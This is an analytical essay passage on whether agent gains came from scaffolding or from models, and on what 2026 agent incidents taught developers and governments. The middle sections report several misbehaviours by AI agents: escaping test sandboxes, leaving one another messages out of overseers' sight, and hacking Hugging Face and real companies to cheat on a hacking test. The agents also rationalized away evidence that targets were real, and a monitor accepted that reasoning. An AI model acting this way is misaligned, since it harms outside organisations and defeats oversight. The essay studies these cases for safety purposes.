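*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test whose problems people have checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the range for the later models Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range is some evidence that scaffolding matters less as models improve, but part of the earlier 20-point range may come from a better model. Anthropic released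 two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in 2024, and reported that the second raised the model's score from 33.4% to 49%.

Programmers sometimes improve an agent by removing scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. They also cite engineers at Anthropic who found that the assumptions built into scaffolding go out of date as models improve. This weakens the case for working on scaffolding early, because early work reduces later gains only if it stays useful.

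There were still useful improvements to make in 2026, though. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that automatically revised a scaffold and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 69.7% to 77%. If AI systems can improve scaffolds themselves, scaffolds may not stay neglected for long.

### The same scaffold with different models

The other way to separate the two contributions is to keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. Mini-SWE-agent suits this well because it has only about 100 lines of code, roughly as many as BabyAGI, and the model's only tool is a terminal. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, it scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. On the newer test by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks using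 mini-SWE-agent.

A programmer could have written mini-SWE-agent in 2023, but GPT-4 could not have done much with it. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved only 11% of the easier SWE-bench problems with an ordinary terminal. Later scores come from different tests and are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is far too large to come from the scaffolding code.

The models became more intelligent, but developers also trained them to use terminals, recover from errors and keep working on long tasks, which AutoGPT's programmers had tried to achieve with code and prompts. In a test with a fixed scaffold, the gains from this training appear as progress in the model. Some of them came from reducing the agent overhang, which includes agent training that developers could have done earlier as well as better scaffolding.

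METR uses simple scaffolds to measure how long a task an AI system can finish. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a system completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs the AI system on the same ones and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the system works for two hours.

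METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period studied, and about every 131 days since 2023. At the first rate the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at the second about sevenfold.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) objects that this misses much real progress. It argues that many of the practical gains came from Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR tested models in its own inferior harness. If so, METR's chart could stay smooth while the agents people use improved suddenly.

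METR (2026) had checked this in February. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It also measured GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which several calls propose actions and others choose among them. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give, and Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

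This mostly answers the objection for agents that work alone. It applies less to agents that a programmer checks on and corrects, which is how people mostly use these products. METR also thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have helped Claude Code and Codex moderately.

### Dividing a gain into two parts

When both the model and the scaffold improve, the share of the gain credited to each can depend on which change comes first, as four of the scores from Zhang and colleagues show.

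| Model | Barest harness | Fullest harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% |

Suppose a company switches from Kimi K2.6 in the barest harness to GLM-5.1 in the fullest, and its score rises by 13.5 points. If it changes the model first, the model adds 0.5 points and the harness adds 13, whereas if it changes the harness first, the harness adds 8.5 and the model adds 5. Both accounts are correct, and they differ because GLM-5.1 gains 4.5 points more from the fullest harness than Kimi K2.6 does.

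Averaging the two orders divides the gain fairly. The harness's share is then (13 + 8.5)/2 = 10.75 points and the model's is (0.5 + 5)/2 = 2.75 points, so the harness accounts for about 80% of the gain. With only 100 tasks, each score could easily be off by a few points, so the model's share is too small to measure well.

Comparing generations of models leads to a very different conclusion. Mini-SWE-agent scored 24 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Switching to OpenHands, a much fuller scaffold, raises the score from 76.8% to 77.6%, if that result also used Opus 4.5. The model then accounts for 24 of the 24.8 points gained, or about 97%. This calculation upgrades the model first and then the scaffold. The reverse order might credit the scaffold with more, because a weaker model might have gained more from OpenHands, but the older model's OpenHands score is missing.

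The overhang argument is about change over years, and over that period most of the measured gain came from the models. A company choosing between rival models this month should still pay attention to its harness.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). It is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the improvement. If a scaffold raises a model's score as much as ten times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

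Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute it would take to match the gains from prompting, tools, scaffolding and other changes that developers can make after the main training. For most of these changes, it would take more than five times as much compute, and for some, more than twenty times. Gundlach and colleagues report an estimate of about ten times for LATS, a scaffold that has the model explore several possible sequences of actions and abandon the poor ones.

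If companies quadrupled their training compute every year, a tenfold gain would be worth about 20 months of scaling. Writing a scaffold costs far less than that, so the estimate supports Christiano's claim that small investments in agents could produce large improvements in 2023. But LATS calls the model many times for each problem, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Each figure holds only for particular models and a particular benchmark, and the figures for several techniques can't be multiplied because the techniques may fix the same mistakes.

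The estimates also apply to early scaffolds. A gain equal to 20 months of scaling is large, but companies have now been scaling and retraining models for much longer than that, and mini-SWE-agent's results show how much that work achieved without an elaborate scaffold.

### Whether a jump came

If investors had neglected scaffolding and then rushed in, agents should have improved suddenly while the models changed little, and progress should have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. If better models were the main cause, agents should have improved with each new model, and even agents with simple scaffolds should have shown most of the gain.

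METR's measurements look more like the second pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. Progress has sped up, but over several years and many models, and the slowdown that should follow a one-off burst has not arrived.

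The chart shows the trend more reliably than it shows a single jump. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A sudden doubling of one model's horizon could therefore be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

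Equal multiples on the chart also represent unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could take a model quickly across the first range, which would look like the release of an overhang.

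Agents may also perform far worse at work than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on that trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Tasks inside a company are messier and harder to check than test tasks, so agents may have a good deal of unused potential there, or the tests may overstate their ability.

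Scores on the Remote Labor Index look more like a jump. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. When the index was introduced, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept. The record rose to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

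Part of this comes from how percentages behave. When agents narrowly fail at almost every project, a moderate improvement can make them succeed at many at once. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) show the pace better. They doubled about every three months between October and July and about every two months after that, which is very fast but not a single jump.

The scaffold had also changed. In the July tests, a second agent opened the files and checked them against the instructions, as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision until it passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, credited this review loop with turning extra spending into better work.

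Three models used the new scaffold in July, and their scores still ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for Fable 5, although the larger budget may explain some of the difference. In Anthropic's November results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. The model evidently matters a great deal. To find out how much the scaffold contributed, someone would have to run the models of October 2025 with the review loop and the larger budget. A score of 10% would mean that those models could already have achieved a large part of the rise up to July, while a score of 3% would mean that newer models account for nearly all of it.

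The recent acceleration may have another cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi, 2026) summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. This weakens the overhang argument, because better agents then bring forward the next models too, which lowers the clawback.

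The lack of a clear jump does not rule out an overhang. Supporters can say that programmers prevented the jump by starting early, as Zvi and Christiano wanted. Smooth progress is equally consistent with that account and with scaffolding never having mattered much. Running old models in newer scaffolds is a better test, and the SWE-agent results come close to it. In 2024, programmers could get much more out of GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent than with the earlier method, but only a small part of what later models can do with a 100-line scaffold.

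The larger overhang was probably in training. Models improved quickly once companies learned to reward them for whole tasks, and DeepSeek's experiment shows how much a model trained only on text could still gain. AutoGPT's users could not have used up this overhang early, because they had neither the computing power nor access to GPT-4's internals. Christiano's case for agents did not cover training either. He revised his post to clarify that he meant progress in scaffolding, which he thought would do little to help anyone train agents end to end.

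## Whether weak agents gave useful warning

Zvi's Plan B works only if early agents fail in ways people can survive and people act on those failures. In 2023 both conditions were only hopes, but by late 2026 there were real failures to compare them with.

A failure is a useful warning shot if it happens while agents are too limited to do irreparable damage, if somebody notices it and works out what caused it, and if developers or governments then do something they would not otherwise have done. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because companies and legislatures change their rules all the time. The best evidence is a statement from whoever made the change that the failure was the reason, but even such a statement should be treated with some caution, since companies like to show that they learn from mistakes.

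### The small disaster people hoped for

Some people hoped in 2023 that the first agent disaster would be small. In one scenario, a later version of AutoGPT breaks into a supercomputer cluster, or tricks a company's IT staff by email, while pursuing an ordinary goal. OpenAI bans it from using the model, the agent stops, and frightened governments sign treaties against training larger models. The person who described this did not want it to happen, but thought such agents would probably fail before they could kill everyone. Someone asked in reply whether anyone could tell that AutoGPT had done it.

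The agents of 2023 were too weak to give useful warning. AutoGPT got stuck in loops and left work unfinished. These failures were easy to notice and did little harm, but fixing them made agents more useful, not safer. Because the agents couldn't finish tasks as simple as comparing boots, they gave nobody practice in containing an agent that can break into a company.

Zvi called AutoGPT harmless that April and, borrowing a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, asked people to update its entry promptly once it became "mostly harmless". He applied that phrase to Moltbook in early 2026. At about the same time, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real companies' systems during a test, and nobody found out until August.

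### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The first such failure to become public happened in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and were looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving one another messages in a shared software service and then found a way onto the internet. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in.

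People first thought one or two agents were involved. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026) and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents did little damage. They took limited private data, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. But the agents had full control of one Hugging Face server and administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, which they used to cheat on an exam. The damage stayed small mainly because their aim was so narrow. Agents with the same access and a worse goal could have done far more harm, so the narrow aim is less reassuring than what people relied on in 2023, when they expected agents to fail for lack of ability.

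Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the breach according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Until then, OpenAI could have cut off the agents' access to the model, but it did not know there was anything to stop.

An earlier and much safer warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI now thinks it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

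### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases of Claude models entering the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case from January in records it had missed. It then scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

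An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

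These failures were also survivable, but they almost went unnoticed. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected anything, and Anthropic found them only when it went looking.

Anthropic also misread the incidents at first. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models were disposed to do. It took some comfort from an unreleased research model that had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When its researchers restarted that model from different points in the record, it usually carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck. They now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection: biased reasoning, in which Claude explained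 away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a business simulation after rationalizing the decision, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic published these findings when it released the models. They are the kind of small, early failure that Plan B relies on, and people noticed them, but Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe.

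### What the developers changed

Both companies changed a good deal in the summer of 2026, though some of the changes had started before anyone knew about the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes an unusually careful distinction between these earlier changes and the ones that came after.

| Change | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|
| Anthropic searches old test records (July) | OpenAI's disclosure |
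| Anthropic pauses security tests and some training, then adds a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen | Its own incidents |
| Anthropic sets rules for outside testers | Its own incidents |
| OpenAI quarantines the main model involved and pauses some training | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI strengthens safeguards on its research systems | The incident and, separately, the abilities of its coming Astra model |
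| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month (April) | Cheating and errors in training; began before July |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Growing exposure to attack; began before July |

The search through old records is the clearest evidence that a warning was useful. Anthropic began it two days after OpenAI's announcement, citing the announcement as the reason, and found failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The pauses are also good evidence, because they held up important work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

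Anthropic responded directly to the four incidents by signing an agreement with METR to investigate them. In October, it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This access may have grown out of the same work, but the order of events is not enough to show that.

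The same caution applies to the models' behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the setting of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But biased reasoning had generally been declining from model to model, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to better training tasks, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the incident. The newer models also caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the results may be weak evidence of how they would treat real targets.

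Anthropic tested one of the new defences, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The system that blocks actions in real time did catch such behaviour reliably.

Companies can also draw different lessons from the same failure. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), it arose from frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models in its defence and had to turn to Chinese ones. The alliance may well help defenders, and it also favours open models, which no company can cut off.

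### What governments changed

Governments had done much less by the end of November. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Lieu presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in a post quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). Two days is little time to write a bill, so the incident may mainly have sped up work that had already begun.

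The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors were responding to, because the breach began inside a test and the main model behind it was never meant for release.

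The Senate got no further. In September it blocked John Kennedy's attempt to pass a separate shutdown bill quickly (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By the end of that month, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July, 1,134 staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build ways of deliberately slowing AI development (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the breach "appears to have sparked" the alarm behind such calls. That caution is sensible, because the letter is about AI systems that automate AI research, which had worried many of the signatories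 for years. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), praised the letter for separating preparations for a slowdown from a demand to slow down now. That distinction probably helped win signatures, but it also meant the letter committed nobody to a change.

### Getting used to harmless failures

A run of harmless failures may also lead people to expect that later failures will be harmless. After the Hugging Face breach, the economist Tyler Cowen apparently took the mild outcome as a reason to worry less. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that this was like judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The breach showed that agents would attack outsiders without instructions, but one mild example is weak evidence of how bad such attacks can get as AI keeps improving.

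Alexander is right about the logic, but the worry is about how people react, and some evidently do find mild outcomes reassuring. He was fairly hopeful himself, having come to think that most people accept an obvious danger only when it arrives but then pay attention, which gives the world a few extra chances. He expects this to fail with a superintelligent system, which would understand the value of warning shots and avoid giving any. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but it did find that Mythos 5, when questioned afterwards, admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

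Warnings can apparently lose their effect inside the companies too. Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. This looks more like overload than complacency, but the effect is similar, and it supports the complaint that commercial development moves faster than problems can be corrected.

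Competition makes it worse. Alexander guessed that removing any one company from the race would slow AI by less than 10%, and the companies say they need governments to hold everyone to the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models by November. This is close to Zvi's gloomy 2023 forecast, although OpenAI shut away the model that led the attack, and the training pauses went further than he expected.

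### Only one history

The record fits both the case for early agents and the case against them, and nobody can rerun 2023 to 2026 with agents arriving later to see which is right. Supporters can argue that a first break-in in 2030, by much stronger agents, would have been far worse. Opponents can argue that without years of commercial work on agents, nothing in 2026 could have broken into Hugging Face, and that by 2030 companies might have had secure test environments and good monitors ready.

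The record is also weaker evidence of survivability than it seems. OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's four make five serious failures without a catastrophe. If each had carried a 45% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all five would have been 0.55⁵, or about 5%, which is unlikely but not absurd. Five failures without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out even a very high risk, and the next agents will be stronger than these. The evidence is also biased, because people can only look back on failures they survived.

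Questions about shorter periods are easier to answer. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would very probably not have searched its records that week. This is good evidence that developers learn from failures, but it does not show that starting early helped, because the failures that led companies to stop training came from some of the most capable agents in existence. Programmers had mostly used the failures of AutoGPT, a weaker agent, to learn how to improve it.

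## Whether to publish what agents can do

Anyone who describes how an agent fails also tells programmers what to fix, which was an awkward problem for evaluators like ARC Evals in 2023.

The overhang argument mattered to evaluators because publishing their findings can speed up progress on agents, and the argument bears on how much harm that does. If faster progress does little harm, so does publishing findings that cause it. But if every day of faster progress is simply a lost day, a report has to do enough good to make up for the lost time.

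In his July 2023 post, Christiano argued that sharing information about what existing AI systems can and can't do makes powerful AI significantly less risky, even if it attracts more investment. He meant sharing evaluators' tasks and results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from the results.

### Two reasons to publish

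One of Christiano's reasons was that understanding AI capabilities is very valuable. The other was that speeding up agents does little harm, because of the clawback and because he thought agents made of readable steps were relatively safe.

Christiano thought either reason was enough to justify sharing information about capabilities. A commenter who was much less sure about speeding up agents still thought the value of understanding justified sharing a lot. Habryka rejected the claim that better agents would be good for safety, but he also guessed that sharing did more good than harm. Christiano admitted that he should perhaps have put the value of understanding first.

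Christiano expected a better understanding of models' abilities to help in several ways. A company that underestimates its models will spend too little on guarding them, because the security it needs depends on what a thief could do with a stolen model. Even a cautious company can go wrong, for instance by assuming that a model can't tell a test from the real world. He also expected evidence of dangerous abilities to strongly influence governments, unless a serious warning shot came first. The clearer the evidence, the harder it would be to defend a reckless policy.

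He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times larger than the costs of acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, for example, the faster progress it caused would add back 2–4%. That ratio was for AI capabilities in general, and he was even more positive about findings that mainly sped up agents.

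### Who learns from the findings

Christiano thought that outsiders, such as officials who have never used an agent, would learn more from such findings than builders, who work with language models every day and already have a good feel for what they can do. The people pushing hardest for faster progress were also already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people enthusiastic would add little. He thought policy was more sensitive to clear evidence and broad agreement.

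He added that recent progress had come mostly from larger and more efficient models and had depended little on researchers knowing the models' limits in detail. He therefore expected publication to speed up progress mainly by attracting money.

AutoGPT is an awkward case for this view. ARC Evals disclosed in *Managing risks of our own work* that Toran Bruce Richards had taken inspiration for AutoGPT from a description of its evaluations. OpenAI had included that description in the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Publication informs programmers outside the AI companies as well as officials, and Richards used what he read to build AutoGPT.

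ARC Evals believed that somebody would soon have built a similar program anyway, since LangChain's developers had worked independently and started before it published anything. A LessWrong user guessed that people who thought of such agents early may have delayed them by a month or two by being careful about discussing them. If the system card cancelled a delay of that size, the harm would be the whole month or two without any clawback, and zero under Christiano's guesses that half a day is returned for each day lost and that later days are worth twice as much.

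The same system card described an agent's exchange with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker did not know a model was involved. The story drew more attention than ARC Evals had expected, so the card alerted the public as well as inspiring a builder.

### What would reverse the ratio

Christiano guessed that the benefits of publishing are 5 to 10 times the harms, but moderate errors in both estimates could erase most or all of that margin. If the benefits are half what he guessed and the harms are three times as large, the ratio falls by a factor of six, to between about 0.8 and 1.7, which would make publishing a close call.

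The ratio also depends on the overhang argument. Christiano gave the clawback and the higher value of later time as reasons that the loss from acceleration was small. In the earlier notation, each day of speed-up has a net loss of 1 − cr present days, where c is the time returned and r is the value of a later day. He did not say what value of cr he used for AI in general. The table shows how his range changes if there is no clawback, which makes the net loss a full day.

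| Value of cr behind the guess | Assumed net cost (days) | Ratio if there is no clawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5–10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5–5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1–2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5–1 |

The two reasons are therefore less independent than they look. Someone who rejects the clawback can still favour publishing, but should first recalculate the ratio without it. If Christiano had counted on the clawback to offset most of the harm, little of his margin would remain without it.

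Publishing also does less good if nobody acts on the findings. Christiano expected the benefits to come through both government policy and precautions by companies. By late 2026 companies had changed much more than governments had, so part of the benefit he hoped for had not arrived.

The value of publishing also depends on when it happens. Christiano thought understanding would be most valuable in the few years after he wrote, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He expected dangerous capabilities to become obvious later anyway. Millions of people have now used agents, so they learn less from another report on a public model than they would have in 2023. But outsiders can't try the models that companies keep for internal use, and findings about those are probably more valuable than they were.

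One publication could also be very harmful even if the average one is not. A reader of Christiano's post worried that some analysis of an agent's failures would unexpectedly lead to a large improvement. The reader wanted evaluators to keep sharing but be ready to reconsider if this happened. That advice would be hard to follow, because people would recognise the harmful publication only after reading it.

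### What helps builders most

The decision is easier for some kinds of information than for others. The table lists six kinds in rough order of how much they helped builders in 2023, starting with the least helpful.

| Information | What a builder gets from it |
|---|---|
| Task results | Evidence that something is possible, and a score to beat |
| Tasks | A way to test new agents |
| Weaknesses | A list of things to fix |
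| Transcripts | The exact step at which each run failed, and often the prompts |
| Agent designs | A scaffold to copy |
| Training methods | A better model, which improves every agent built on it |

Describing an agent's weaknesses helps builders more than reporting its results, because the fix is sometimes obvious. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, ARC Evals, August 2023) gives a small example. GPT-4 kept trying to use a file-summarising command on web addresses, so the team added a sentence to the instructions saying that this would not work. A builder who reads about the problem can make the same change in a minute. They could not have worked out what to change from a score of zero on the task.

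Helping people understand agents is a good reason to publish agents' results and weaknesses, which tell an outsider a lot. It is a much weaker reason to publish a scaffold's code, since an official learns little from reading it. The case for releasing code rests mostly on the claim that speeding up agents does little harm. One reader took Christiano's post to mean that evaluations, scaffolding and prompts were fine to share but methods for training the underlying models were not. That division makes sense only to someone who accepts the overhang argument or thinks scaffolded agents are safer.

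Tasks probably now belong lower in the table, closer to the things that help builders most. In 2023 a published task was mainly a test. Developers now train agents by rewarding them for completing whole tasks, so a large set of realistic tasks with automatic scoring is training material. A dozen tasks that a person must score, like those ARC Evals used, are much less useful for training than thousands that a program can score. Publishing a task can also spoil it as a test, because later models may have seen it in training.

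### What ARC Evals released on 1 August 2023

ARC Evals was cautious at first. In a talk earlier in 2023, one of its researchers said that the team's default was not to publish capabilities or techniques it discovered. The team planned a safety oversight board of people with less stake in the project, who would check its claim that the work did more good than harm. The researcher expected public evaluations to come after a delay.

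The first public report was a compromise. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, to see how close they were to surviving on their own, which would mean earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and adapting when a plan failed. The 12 tasks were meant to be easier than that, and ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a volunteer's university login with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

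The team published specifications for all 12 tasks and outlined how the agents worked. It also summarised an attempt at the fake email, in which the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. The summary gives readers a much better idea of what GPT-4 could do than a score would.

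The team withheld the agents' code, complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of strengths and weaknesses. Safety researchers could ask for access, and the team planned to share some of this material with AI companies and policymakers. It said it might publish the rest later if the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis justified doing so.

ARC Evals left some material out of its report, although its best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk. The team broadly sympathised with Christiano's arguments but was less confident in them than he was, and its staff disagreed among themselves. Some people who checked a draft for dangers had significant concerns about releasing more. Because there was no consensus and there had been little public debate, the team chose to be careful for the time being.

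Christiano agreed that small groups should not act alone against the general view of a risk, but he believed that most safety researchers supported sharing. He cited no evidence for this. He also denied that silence was the safe default, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI could do might lead to catastrophe. That April, *The Agency Overhang* had advised researchers to publish nothing about what agents could do.

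Withholding the code did not stop others from repeating the work. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a new agent that reproduced results from the ARC Evals report when run on its published tasks. The original scaffold was evidently not hard to replace, so keeping it secret delayed builders very little. The secrecy also did little harm, since officials did not need the code.

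The published tasks were also useful because readers could check the results. In the discussion of *ARC Evals new report*, one reader described getting ChatGPT to write a working program for counting the dogs in a picture, a task on which the team's agents had done poorly. The same reader tried using a commercial web agent to find a company's new employees. In about 20 minutes it found the email addresses of two people who had joined within seven months, slightly over the task's six-month limit. The reader thought evaluators should ask what any agent could do with a reasonable number of attempts and some help.

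The team replied that it had run each agent only once, with no help, and that other people could almost certainly do better. It had never claimed that GPT-4 couldn't do the tasks. But a policymaker might easily have read the results that way, and the correction was possible only because the tasks were public.

### Scores that companies might compete for

A commenter on Christiano's post worried that AI companies would compete to do best on ARC Evals' tests, to show that they had the most capable model. The commenter wasn't sure how bad this would be, but suggested that the team publish only the best result on each task. The speaker in the 2023 talk had similarly feared that people would try to raise a score even though it measured something dangerous.

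A member of the team answered that its report already did something similar. The report gave the number of agents that completed each task without naming them. If only one of the four agents succeeded, a reader could not tell whether it ran on GPT-4 or Claude. The method is imperfect, because only one agent used Claude, so any count of two or more must include GPT-4. It also hides whose model succeeded, which a government would want to know when deciding which company to question first.

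METR, as the team is now called, no longer hides such comparisons for public models. Its time-horizon chart names each model, and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls the chart the most closely watched measure in AI. Companies may well want to score highly on it, but customers already pay for agents that can finish long tasks, so the chart probably adds little to the pressure to build them.

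### Surprised safety researchers

Secrecy can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. One commenter, who worked on using language models for safety research, said that some people had known agents like AutoGPT were coming but had mostly kept quiet, and many others who were concerned about AI were taken by surprise. Meanwhile, capabilities researchers had been discussing such ideas openly. The commenter feared that this would happen again and that safety researchers would react too slowly.

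This objection is strongest when builders already have the information. If programmers are sharing ways to keep an agent from getting stuck in loops, a safety researcher who stays silent slows nobody down and leaves colleagues less prepared. The objection is weaker when only one group has made a discovery. The commenter still thought that, on balance, existing secrecy policies should stay in place for now.

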